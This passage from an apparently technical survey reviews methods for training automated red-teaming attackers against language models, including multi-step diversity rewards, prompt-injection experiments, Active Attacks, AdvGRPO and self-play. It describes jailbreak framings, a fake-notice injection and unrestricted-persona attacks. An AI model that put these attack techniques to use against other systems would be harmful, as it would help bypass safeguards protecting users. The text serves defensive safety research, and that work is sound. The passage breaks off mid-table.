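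Judges that assign one style to each attack cannot detect this overlap. As a partial check, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* used a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to relabel the styles. The full method's score fell by 2% to 10% but stayed well ahead of the others, so its lead does not depend on one judge's labels. However, the second judge chose from the same eleven styles, so it would also miss a framing that several of them share.

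A grid also shows little about variety within a cell, because its scores keep only the best prompt for each combination of category and style. An attacker with one attack per cell gets the same score as one with fifty. The GFlowNet training should help preserve that variety, but the study does not measure it.

Varying the attacker's instructions is a less demanding remedy. Beutel and colleagues draw each prompt from several templates with different example attacks, though they do not report how much this adds. The theory suggests that the examples matter more than the rest of the template. The anchor changes with the example, so the attacker loses reward if it always writes the same text. If only the surrounding instructions change, the same attack earns the same reward every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues' proposal to train with several sets of instructions has the same weakness unless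 the prompt reward checks that the attacker follows each set.

### Who writes the list

The list of conditions limits how much variety conditioning can add. Rainbow Teaming's standard grid holds at most 100 prompts per run, one for each cell. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are fixed in advance, and suggest storing several prompts in each cell, adding features or having a program discover new categories. More features would require a longer search. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 iterations average 20 per cell, and a third feature with ten values would reduce that to two.

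The meaning of a full grid also depends on the choice of features. In a cybersecurity test, Samvelyan and colleagues used ten kinds of cyberattack and ten ranges of prompt length as features. Filling that grid shows that the target fails on both short and long requests, but not that it fails against different styles of persuasion.

Generated lists can be much longer, and a developer can extend them with another request. They may still be narrow, because a model given two examples is likely to write goals like them, and a list taken from human red teaming contains only what those people thought of. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure the diversity of goals, so they do not show how varied their lists are. A grid can give every category equal weight, but it cannot include a category that nobody thought of.

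People can also supply conditions that a model would not. In *PersonaTeaming*'s study of 11 practitioners, ten based a persona on themselves, drawing mostly on their hobbies and background. Their third-person personas had more skills and expertise. Some participants found it harder to push towards harmful requests when writing as "I", so the form of the condition can affect which attacks people are willing to explore.

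Unlike an archive, a trained attacker can accept a condition it was not trained on. Beutel and colleagues tested their attacker on goals it had not seen. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) also generate the examples, disguises and scoring criteria for each goal, and their attacker improved even on kinds of goal kept out of training. A developer who discovers a new risk can therefore describe it in a sentence and test it immediately, though the attacker may still use only the few strategies it learned in training.

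## Rewarding each attempt for differing from earlier ones

An attacker given a list of goals asks for different harms, but it can still ask for all of them in the same way. To address this, the second half of Beutel and colleagues' method has the attacker try the same goal several times in a row. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and gets a lower reward for an attempt that resembles one of them.

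### One goal, five attempts

In training, each episode is a conversation with five attempts. The training program gives the attacker a goal and an example attack, and the attacker writes its first attempt. The target answers, and the judge scores the answer. The program then reports whether the attack succeeded, which here means a score above 0.1, and prompts the attacker for a different attack on the same goal. From the second attempt on, it also warns the attacker if the attack was too similar to earlier ones. The attacker writes each new attempt with the whole conversation in its context.

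Each attempt earns its own reward:

reward = success × closeness to the example × difference from earlier attempts × length factor.

The reward includes closeness only for the first attempt, and it includes difference only for later ones. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the factors worked best, because the attacker cannot make up for a low score on one factor with a high score on another.

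Training does not credit an attempt with the rewards of later ones, so the attacker learns to write the best next attack given what it has already tried, but not to plan a series of attacks. Beutel and colleagues chose this design to keep the experiments simple and left planning to future work.

### Removing the goal from the comparison

The simplest measure of difference is one minus the cosine similarity between the new attempt and the most similar earlier one. But all the attempts in an episode share a goal, which makes their embeddings alike. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, measured how much the goal matters, using attacks on 50 harmful requests. With one encoder, two attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.35. An attacker could therefore look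 different most easily by changing the subject. (In Tava's measurements, with another encoder and other attacks, the goal made little difference, so the size of the problem varies.)

Beutel and colleagues treat the embedding as the sum of a goal part and a style part, and compare only the style parts. They collect the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a training batch. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, turns these into a matrix Q of perpendicular directions that span the same space. For an attempt p with embedding φ(p),

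P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

difference = 1 − highest cosine similarity between style(p) and the style part of any earlier attempt.

Multiplying by P keeps only the part of the embedding that lies in the goals' space, so subtracting the result leaves everything else.

The typical difference depends on the attempt's position, because a fifth attempt has four earlier ones to resemble and a second has only one. To adjust for this, the program subtracts the batch mean from each difference, divides by the batch standard deviation plus 0.1, and passes the result z through 1 / (1 + exp(−5z)), which gives a final score between 0 and 1.

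### Three attempts in numbers

Suppose the goal is again to make the target urge the user to exercise, and that embeddings have only three components, the first of which represents the goal. The attacker writes a polite request, then the same request with a word changed, then a fake notice from the website the target is reading. The embeddings of these three attempts are (0.90, 0.44, 0.00), (0.90, 0.42, 0.12) and (0.90, 0.10, 0.42), and differences in the batch have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

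| | Polite request | One word changed | Fake notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the example | 0.73 | – | – |
| Highest similarity, whole embedding | – | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Highest similarity, style only | – | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Difference score | – | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Length factor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Reward | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

The fake notice is longer and works less often than the reworded request, but it receives a far higher reward. After the second attempt, the program would send the attacker feedback that the attack had succeeded but was too similar to earlier ones.

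If the goal were not removed, the differences would be only 0.01 and 0.10. If their batch mean and standard deviation were both 0.05, the scores would be about 0.2 and 0.8, so the attacker would lose much less by repeating itself.

### What a new episode forgets

An attacker trained with Hong and colleagues' history-wide novelty bonus never sees its earlier attacks. Once training and the bonus end, it has no record of what it has just written. The multi-step attacker sees its earlier attempts, so it can keep varying its attacks after training.

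However, each episode starts with an empty record, so an attack used in a thousand earlier episodes earns about as much as it did the first time. The reward is therefore nearly stationary, meaning that the same attack after the same earlier attempts in an episode earns about the same throughout training. It is not exactly stationary because the difference score depends on the other attacks in the batch. A stationary reward lets training settle, but it gives the attacker no reason to keep searching once it has enough good attacks to fill an episode. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* instead proposes a technique called Defender, which blocks the reward for any prompt already found. This deliberately makes the reward non-stationary, so the attacker has to keep looking for new prompts.

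Suppose that, ignoring closeness and length, the three framings from earlier sections score 1.0 for the thriller, 0.9 for the training course and 0.1 for the translation exercise. The attacker opens with the thriller. On the second attempt, repeating the thriller would earn about 0.01, while the training course earns 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.87. Multi-step RL therefore preserves the training course, which plain RL would drop. By the third attempt, no unused framing is likely to succeed, but the translation earns 0.10, ten times as much as a repeat. If an episode has more attempts than there are working strategies, the reward encourages the attacker to write new attacks that fail.

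The attacker would also write the three framings in the same order in every episode, so a developer would need to run it for three attempts per goal to see them all. Running it once per goal would produce only thrillers.

### Prompt injection

Beutel and colleagues used attackers about the size of GPT-3.5, with no safety training, against GPT-4 Turbo. They did three training runs for each RL method. They then ran every attacker for ten attempts per goal, twice as many as in training, always taking its most probable output.

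In the prompt injection experiments, the attackers trained on 4,664 examples with the injection in a web page. The 1,102 test examples used new goals and placed the injection in the result of a function call. In the table, a higher diversity score means more varied attacks, and the ± figures show variation between runs.

| Attacker | Diversity, whole embedding | Diversity, style only | Success rate |
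|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2% |
| RL, single attempts | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 32% ± 10 |
| Multi-step RL, whole embedding | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 42% ± 4 |
| Multi-step RL, style only | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 35% ± 3 |

Multi-step RL did not make the attacks clearly more varied on average over the ten attempts. The style-only reward raised style diversity from 0.56 to 0.62, a smaller gain than the variation between runs, and diversity over the whole embedding did not rise. The evidence for multi-step RL is stronger when the attempts are compared in order, because the multi-step attackers' attacks became more varied from the first attempt to the tenth. The single-attempt attackers' attacks did not, although the program's instructions were to try something different each time, so asking for variety is evidently not enough without a reward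 for it. In the printed samples, the single-attempt attacker's tenth attack is almost the same as its first.

There is no comparison with plain RL or the curiosity method here, because neither has a general classifier that can recognise every kind of injection.

### Unsafe answers

Beutel and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation classifier to determine whether attacks seeking unsafe answers had succeeded, so they could include plain RL and Hong and colleagues' curiosity method.

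| Attacker | Diversity, whole embedding | Diversity, style only | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain RL | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 96% ± 5 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 69% ± 42 |
| RL, single attempts | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 89% ± 5 |
| Multi-step RL, whole embedding | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 86% ± 9 |
| Multi-step RL, style only | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 79% ± 13 |

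The clearest gain from multi-step RL is the rise in style diversity from 0.31 to 0.48, which is about four times the variation between runs. Beutel and colleagues call the loss of effectiveness marginal in their abstract. That is fair for the whole-embedding version, which lost three percentage points compared with single attempts. The style-only version lost ten points, though this is within the variation between its runs. Plain RL and the multi-step attackers all found at least one attack that the classifier accepted within ten attempts at each goal.

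The comparison with the curiosity method is less reliable. If ± is a standard deviation, at least one of the curiosity method's three runs succeeded only about a fifth of the time. Its novelty bonus also compared attacks with only the previous ten batches rather than the whole history, and the weights were the defaults Hong and colleagues chose for much smaller attackers.

Beutel and colleagues then removed parts of the reward and ran each version once. Multi-step RL added variety beyond what rewarding closeness to the examples provided, though the attacks succeeded slightly less often. But the multi-step attackers seldom achieved their specific goals. Much of the variety therefore comes from attacks that draw an unsafe answer other than the one requested.

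### Looking different by cheaper means

Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily make an attack look different by adding arbitrary text. They added the length factor to discourage this, and also because people are more likely to come across short attacks. The factor falls from nearly 1 at a length of 100 to about 0.5 at 200 and then stays there, so it never cuts an attack's reward by more than about half. If the attacker in the worked example had padded the polite request with enough unrelated text to earn a difference score of 0.97, it would earn 0.8 × 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.39 even at the full length penalty, compared with 0.01 for the unpadded repeat.

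Odd wording is another easy way to look different. In the printed injection samples, the style-only attacker starts with polite requests. By the tenth attempt it has switched to slang and joking sign-offs, but its strategy is still just to ask the target to put something at the start of its answer.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports the same weakness in two later prompt injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding low word overlap or large embedding distance, and PISmith's developers rewarded token entropy, but both attackers kept reusing similar strategies. *PIPETTE* instead breaks attacks down into reusable components and rewards a successful attack that the components found so far cannot explain.

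Removing the goal from the embedding is also imperfect. The directions that Beutel and colleagues remove come from the goals in the current batch, so a subject that none of those goals mentions counts partly as style. This might explain some of the stranger attacks meant to elicit unsafe answers. By the tenth attempt, the whole-embedding attacker wrote nearly the same question about a university's power supply for two unrelated goals, and the style-only attacker wrote about tax fraud and ransomware for those goals. Several of these attacks break off mid-phrase.

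The method defines the goal part using the embeddings of example attacks, so it removes the examples' style along with the goal. If an attack copies its example word for word, nothing is left to compare. If it almost copies the example, the small remainder may point in a nearly random direction, which looks like a distinctive style. That may be why the untrained attacker, whose injections are often close copies of the examples, has the highest style diversity in the table.

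### The same sequence in every episode

An attacker rewarded for differences within an episode can still repeat the same sequence of attacks in every episode. Beutel and colleagues calculate diversity over all the attacks written at the same attempt number, across goals, which provides a partial check. If every episode followed the same sequence, the third attacks on all the goals would share a style and the score would be low. In the unsafe-answer experiment, the multi-step attackers scored 0.38 and 0.48, compared with 0.05 for plain RL, so they did not follow a single sequence.

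The samples are still very repetitive. The style-only attacker opens almost every injection with the same kind of polite question, and its tenth attempts are nearly all slang. The first attempt is the most likely to be repetitive, because no difference reward applies to it.

The attackers may also follow a fixed sequence of attacks for each goal. They always took their most probable output, so running one again on the same goal would produce the same ten attacks if the target and judge responded in the same way. To get more variety, a developer would have to run longer episodes or make the attacker's choices more random. Longer episodes seem promising because variety kept increasing beyond the five attempts used in training. Beutel and colleagues did not measure how much attacks vary between repeated episodes on the same goal.

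### Testing with a different measure

Beutel and colleagues' style score uses the same embeddings and the same removal of goals as the reward, so an attacker trained on that reward should score well even if the score measured style poorly. In both experiments, the style-only attacker did better on style diversity, but the whole-embedding attacker did about as well or slightly better on whole-embedding diversity. Beutel and colleagues describe these results as evidence that the method works as intended, but also say that the field needs better measures of diversity. They note that the curiosity attacker's prompts looked much alike to a human reader despite their diversity scores.

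Song and colleagues provide a more independent test of the idea. They still remove the goals from attacks before comparing them, but they compare attacks within a GRPO group instead of successive attempts. They also compare each attack with similar ones from earlier in training. To remove the goals, they use LEACE, which changes embeddings so that no linear classifier can recover the goal from them. Their attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model, writes a whole multi-turn conversation at once, without access to its other attempts.

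They add a reward for strategies that are rare in the group, similar to the one that Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed but did not test. A language model labels the strategies in each attack. If p is the share of each strategy in one attack and p̄ is its average share in the group, the reward is

−Σ p log p̄ + 0.3 × Σ p log p.

If three quarters of a group's strategies are fictional framings and one quarter are professional ones, a purely fictional attack receives a diversity reward of 0.29 and a purely professional one receives 1.39. Only effective attacks receive any of the diversity rewards.

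Song and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on 30 goals, with five attacks on each. They measured diversity over the whole embedding, so the diversity score does not depend on LEACE.

| Version | Success on first attack | Diversity within a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| Goal left in the embeddings | 70.7% | 0.220 |
| No reward for rare strategies | 57.3% | 0.235 |
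| No embedding rewards | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Effectiveness threshold set to zero | 41.3% | 0.321 |

Removing the goal made attacks more varied even by a measure that still included the goal. This is better evidence for Beutel and colleagues' idea than their own style score, though the test is small. Setting the effectiveness threshold to zero produced the most variety but the fewest successes.

Song and colleagues also counted the strategies in equal numbers of successful attacks on three commercial models, using a list of 397 strategies that played no part in training. Their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, an attacker trained only for success. Its embedding diversity was slightly higher than that of TROJail, the most varied of the earlier attackers, on one set of goals and slightly lower on the other.

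Diversity rewards can also make training unreliable. When Padmakumar and colleagues added one to their goal-conditioned attacker, some runs produced more varied attacks that succeeded more often on unfamiliar goals, but in others training collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Beutel and colleagues likewise report results that varied considerably between runs and were sensitive to the design of the reward.

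A series of attempts can also help an attacker refine one attack instead of varying it. In *GPT-Red*, a later OpenAI project, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let an attacker test drafts on the target before submitting a final version. An attacker that they did not train succeeded more often this way than with the same number of independent attempts. In training, GPT-Red is rewarded only for its final attack, when that attack succeeds within the rules of the scenario. After reading samples, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks on the same task vary widely, which they attribute to training against many targets.

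## Updating the target while the attacker trains

Novelty bonuses, reward-proportional sampling, goal lists and multi-step rewards all change how the attacker learns. A developer can also change the target model. While the target stays fixed, the attacker can keep earning the same reward by repeating one easy attack. If the developer fine-tunes the target to refuse that attack, the attacker no longer gets the reward and has to find another attack.

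The idea is older than the current methods. Tava cites MART (multi-round automatic red teaming), a 2023 method that alternates between improving an attacking model and improving its target. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) mentions even earlier "build-break-fix" work, in which people attacked a system and developers repaired it between rounds.

### From easy attacks to harder ones

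Suppose again that the thriller, the training course and the translation earn average rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, that the starting model uses them equally often, and that the KL penalty has a β of 0.1. Also suppose that fine-tuning the target on a framing cuts that framing's reward to 0.05. The table gives the best attacker at each stage.

| Target | Thriller | Training course | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
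| Original | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Refuses thrillers | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Refuses thrillers and training courses | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Yun and colleagues call this progression an easy-to-hard curriculum. The attacks collected over the three stages cover all three framings, but the second attacker writes almost only training courses. Updating the target can therefore produce a varied collection of attacks even if an individual attacker mostly writes one kind.

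The argument also depends on how far the target generalises from its fine-tuning. If it learns to refuse requests framed as thrillers but not as crime stories, the attacker only has to change the genre. A target that learns to refuse anything that mentions fiction will also refuse legitimate requests from novelists.

The attacker may also fail to find the next weakness. Once it rarely uses the training-course framing, most of its groups of 16 attacks will not include it, and under GRPO the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails. A fresh copy of the starting model, which uses the three framings equally often, would leave that framing out of only about one group in 650.

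### Restarting the attacker in Active Attacks

Active Attacks combines target updates with restarts. Yun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and Llama Guard 2 as the judge, and tested four small targets with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the attacker on example attacks, which gave them the starting model. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker trains for 1,000 updates against the current target, with the same kind of GFlowNet loss that Lee and colleagues used. The program adds every attack that scores above a threshold to a permanent collection.
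2. The target, under an instruction to refuse, writes a refusal to each attack in the collection.
3. The developers fine-tune the target for 200 steps on the attacks paired with these refusals.
4. They replace the attacker with a new copy of the starting model and empty its replay buffer.

Training lasts 5,000 attacker updates and includes four rounds of target fine-tuning. Emptying the buffer matters because its rewards come from the old target, so attacks that the new target refuses would still have high rewards. The collection is kept through every restart, so the target trains on old attacks as well as new ones and is less likely to lose its earlier repairs. At the end, Yun and colleagues train a final attacker to imitate the whole collection. They also fine-tune the final target on the mixture from all rounds, to avoid favouring the most recent attacks.

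Updating the target does remove the attacker's reward. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct withstood 9% of the attacks from a GFlowNet trained without target updates. After fine-tuning on 1,024 of that attacker's prompts, it withstood 99.8%.

In a run against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, attacker training took 22 hours 34 minutes, and periodically fine-tuning the target added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%. The added time is small because fine-tuning requires no new attacks or scoring. The percentage would probably be higher with a larger target, since the attacker and the target in this run were both 1.5-billion-parameter models.

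Each restart throws away what the attacker has learned, so every attacker gets 1,000 updates instead of 5,000. Yun and colleagues always updated the target and restarted the attacker together, so their results do not show how much each contributes.

### Six categories in six examples

Yun and colleagues report that Active Attacks found attacks in 6 of Llama Guard 2's 11 hazard categories. The evidence is a table with six example prompts for each method. The six from Active Attacks fall into six categories, the most that six examples could cover. The examples from each of the other methods fall into a single category. A plain policy gradient and PPO with a novelty bonus both produced attacks on computer networks, and the GFlowNet without target updates produced questions about how to find people's home addresses. For the other three targets, the examples from Active Attacks cover six, five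 and four categories.

One of the six prompts asks how doctors treat tetanus, and the target correctly recommends an antitoxin. The judge counted this as a request for specialised advice, so the prompt adds a category without revealing a failure. The harms vary, but three of the other prompts share a template, opening with "Is it wrong to".

A larger comparison uses categorical distance, which is essentially the share of pairs of attacks with different category labels. It is 0 if all attacks belong to one category and about 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six. Yun and colleagues introduced it because GFlowNet attacks scored well on embedding distance while staying in a few categories. By this measure, Active Attacks was more varied than the other methods against all four targets, and its variety rose from round to round until it levelled off after five rounds. Categorical distance measures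 the variety of goals, and the limit of 20 tokens per prompt left the attackers little room for varied strategies.

Active Attacks had a smaller advantage over the GFlowNet alone when another classifier, HarmAug-Guard, replaced the original judge. The mean embedding distance was 0.53 versus 0.47, and the success rate was 87% versus 82%. The 87% is doubtful because the mean and its error (87.35 ± 0.15) are identical to those reported for the original judge, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

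The strongest evidence for Active Attacks is that many of its attacks still worked on targets repaired with the GFlowNet's attacks, while the GFlowNet's attacks almost never worked on targets repaired with those from Active Attacks.

### Alternating updates in AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, updates the attacker for ten steps with the target frozen, then the target for ten steps with the attacker frozen. It alternates this way for up to 500 steps and never restarts the attacker. Both models learn by GRPO, and GPT-4.1 scores both.

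The attacker's main reward is the attack score, between 0 and 1, and the target's reward on the same answer is one minus that score. Half of each target batch consists of harmless requests, for which the target's reward is relevance × detail / 100, with relevance and detail each scored out of ten. A target that refused everything would therefore lose its reward on half of the batch. The target also gets zero reward when more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because it could otherwise evade the scorer by changing language.

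Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone, against GPT-4.1. When both models started untrained, the target soon dominated, since refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. This is a problem for the easy-to-hard argument, because an attacker that no longer earns reward may keep failing. In Active Attacks, each new attacker had only its initial fine-tuning when it faced a hardened target, but it still found successful attacks. This may have worked because the small targets in that study still had enough weaknesses, which might not be true of a well-defended model.

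The next table gives results for a Qwen2.5-7B target. The first four columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded on standard collections, and the last shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the target answered. AdvGame trains a separate attacker and target by comparing pairs of outputs, and Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles.

| Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
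|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |

AdvGRPO made the target much safer, and the target still answered harmless requests more reliably than those trained with the other two methods. The larger attacker helped on every collection, but least on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that ask the target to take on an unrestricted persona. More training against a stronger attacker evidently did little to protect the target from attacks unlike those the attacker wrote.

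These figures come from single runs. In a separate test with three runs per version, starting with an untrained attacker raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 22% to 32%, but those runs varied by 17 points. Alternating after every step instead of every ten made little difference in that test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' evidence that co-training itself narrows the attacks is weaker than their summary suggests. They report that their attackers settled on a few framings, but the measurements and printed samples come from attackers trained against GPT-4.1, which was not updated. When co-training, they still kept the target from the point where the attack reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting it to the attacker's narrow range. Direct measurements of a co-trained attacker come from Tava, whose three earlier runs ended with about 60% of their initial spread.

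### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam reports the opposite result. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and target, so every update changed both. In each game the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it as an attack, after some private reasoning. The same model, without access to that reasoning, then answers the attack. (*Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes a similar system, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues also use a single model for both roles.)

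A judge labels whether the attack is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker wins if it draws a harmful answer or gets the target to refuse a harmless request, and the target receives the opposite reward. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the request's original intent, harmful or harmless. Training normalises the two roles' rewards separately so that the weights they share can learn from opposing rewards.

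Liu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that the target answers every prompt safely at equilibrium, the state in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the target would do better by refusing everything. The proof doesn't show that training reaches equilibrium, and it doesn't cover how varied the attacks are during training.

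For comparison, an attacker trained against a fixed target converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the requests it had to rewrite were about other things. GPT-4o sorted the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86% of the attacks on the fixed target, while none exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 against the fixed target and 4.6 in self-play. Self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied, as measured by embeddings.

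Many of the self-play attacks probably failed, though. By the end of training, the target answered safely almost every time, while the attacker trained against a fixed target kept a high success rate. Liu and colleagues measured diversity across all the attacks written for a held-out set of requests, apparently including those that failed. A fairer comparison would count only the tactics used in successful attacks on the same target.

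Another of their results suggests that a changing target is not enough to keep attacks varied. When they removed the private reasoning but kept self-play, the attacks were less varied than in any other setup, including the one with a fixed target. The shared weights are a further complication, because training the model to answer requests safely also changes how it writes attacks.

The reported safety results also conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their Self-RedTeam figures from the AdvGame study, in which the trained Qwen2.5-7B target answered 83% of harmless XSTest requests and failed on 37% of the DAN attacks. Liu and colleagues report 96% and 22% for the same target model. The two studies report nearly the same results for the model before training, so the difference must come from how the target was trained or how it was tested afterward.

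### Why the findings differ

In Tava's comparison, target updates delayed narrowing by about six attacker updates but did not prevent it. This seems to contradict both Active Attacks and Self-RedTeam, but the four set-ups differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Active Attacks | AdvGRPO | Self-RedTeam | Tava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | In proportion to reward | Several rewards, GRPO | Several rewards, PPO variant | Success only, GRPO |
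| Target update | 200 steps every 1,000 attacker updates | 10 steps every 10 attacker steps | Every step, shared weights | About 12 steps every 2 attacker updates |
| Attacker restarted | Every round | Never | Never | Never |
| What was measured | Harm categories | Only attackers with a fixed target | Tactics and embeddings | Embeddings within each goal |
| Result | More varied than with a fixed target | Narrow | More varied than with a fixed target | About as narrow as with a fixed target |

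The most important difference is probably how strongly the target was trained. The easy-to-hard argument depends on old attacks no longer working, and in Tava's experiment most still worked. Over the last four updates, 57% to 65% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks succeeded against the current target, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen one. Each of Tava's target updates used at most 96 examples, while an update in Active Attacks processed about 200,000, counting repeats.

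From the eighth round, Tava's target preferred refusals to harmful answers more strongly than the original model did on every training pair that Tava checked. But a stronger preference may still be too weak to produce a refusal. The updates also barely affected refusals of harmless requests, which rose by at most one out of 56. Tava's results therefore apply only to a lightly trained target.

Restarts may explain much of the remaining difference. Tava's attacker kept what it had learned from one target update to the next, and by the end hypothetical framing made up 57% to 62% of its attacks on the development goals. The attacker with the frozen target alternated between hypothetical framing and requests for another format. In this pair of runs, updating the target did not lead the attacker to a wider range of strategies. An attacker in Active Attacks can collapse just as badly within a round,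 but the next round's attacker starts afresh, and the collection keeps the attacks from earlier rounds.

The measures also make Yun and colleagues' attacker look more varied than Tava's. Tava scored what one attacker writes at one point in training for a fixed list of goals, so finding new harms could not raise the score. Yun and colleagues scored an attacker trained on everything found so far and gave credit for new harms. An attacker that used one framing per round and changed it every round would look collapsed on Tava's measure and varied on theirs. The full collection of attacks matters more for repairing a target, while Tava's measure is better for estimating how an attacker would behave if a developer kept sampling from it.

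The attacker's training objective seems to matter less. Yun and colleagues also added target updates and restarts to a plain policy gradient and to PPO with a novelty bonus, and both became stronger attackers than the originals. But no study has changed one factor at a time. A useful experiment would repeat Tava's three arms with and without restarts, update the target long enough to make the old attacks fail, and measure both the current attacker and the accumulated attacks.

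Published accounts from AI developers do not settle whether updating the target prevents mode collapse. Microsoft reports the collapse in AdvGRPO. OpenAI credits the variety of GPT-Red's attacks to training against many targets, which is another way to stop one weakness from dominating the reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest a pool of targets but did not try one.

A developer can also remove the reward for old strategies without changing the target. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues keep the target frozen and update their record of known strategies throughout training, because with a fixed record the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and keep repeating that strategy. With a frozen target, every successful attack exposes a weakness in the original model. Attacks found late in Active Attacks beat a repaired version of the target and may not work on the original. Even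 so, the final attacker succeeded 89% of the time on average against the four original targets.

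## What diversity costs in attack success

Some remedies for mode collapse lower the attack success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues' entropy bonus and Beutel and colleagues' reward for differences in style each lowered it by about ten percentage points. Ozcam and colleagues' attacker, however, produced more varied attacks and succeeded more often. Whether more variety lowers success depends on how varied and successful the attacker already is.

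To compare attackers, a developer can give each one the same number of attempts and record its success rate and its number of distinct successes, counting each cluster of similar successful attacks as one. One attacker beats another outright if it does at least as well on both figures and better on one. The frontier consists of the attackers that no other attacker beats outright. An attacker below the frontier can improve on both figures, so only those on it must give up some success to gain variety.

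### When variety must cost success

A low success rate limits the number of distinct successful attacks, as it did for Jailbreak-R1, so an attacker that usually fails can often improve both its success rate and its diversity. If a target had 1,000 separate weaknesses, each of which some attack exploited every time, an attacker that could produce all of those attacks could make 1,000 different attempts and succeed every time. The trade-off between success rate and diversity therefore appears only when the attacker runs out of attacks that always work.

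Suppose an attacker has one attack that never fails and wants to add another that works with probability p. Getting one success from the new attack takes 1/p attempts on average, of which 1/p − 1 fail. With 1,024 attempts in total, adding an attack that works half the time causes one failure on average, which lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points. Adding one that works 10% of the time causes nine failures and lowers the rate by 0.9 points, and adding one that works 1% of the time causes 99 failures and lowers it by 9.7 points. Adding variety therefore reduces success only slightly until the remaining attacks are unreliable. The reduction also shrinks as the total number of attempts grows, because the same number of failures is a smaller share of them.

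These are the lowest possible costs, because they assume that the attacker knows which attacks to try and stops after one success with each. A language model samples its attacks at random, so it needs about three times as many attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success with the new attack. It must also find that attack.

### Why one fixed weight can miss a good compromise

Novelty bonuses add a diversity score, multiplied by a fixed weight w, to the reward for attack success. Suppose training could produce any of three attackers, whose diversity scores range from 0 to 1.

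| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Total at w = 0.6 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

The middle attacker is on the frontier, since neither of the others beats it on both figures. But no weight w makes it the best choice, because it beats the narrow attacker only if w is above 1 and the broad attacker only if w is below 0.58. As w rises past 0.69, the best attacker changes from narrow to broad, and success drops from 95% to 40%. A developer who instead asked for the most diverse attacker with at least 70% success would get the middle one.

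A developer who keeps both extreme attackers can fill this gap by mixing their attacks. Taking 64% from the narrow attacker and 36% from the broad one gives 75% success and a diversity score of at least 0.39, if diversity is measured as mean embedding distance. The fixed weight is a more serious problem when the developer wants a single attacker or cannot tell in advance which weight will give the desired success rate.

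In a course report, two Stanford students ran a small test of how well a fixed weight controls the balance. They trained attackers that hold three-turn conversations with the target, and added a bonus for the first success in each cell of a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. They tried six weights on the bonus, with one training run for each.

| Weight on the bonus | Success rate | Cells with a success, of 100 |
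|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 25 |
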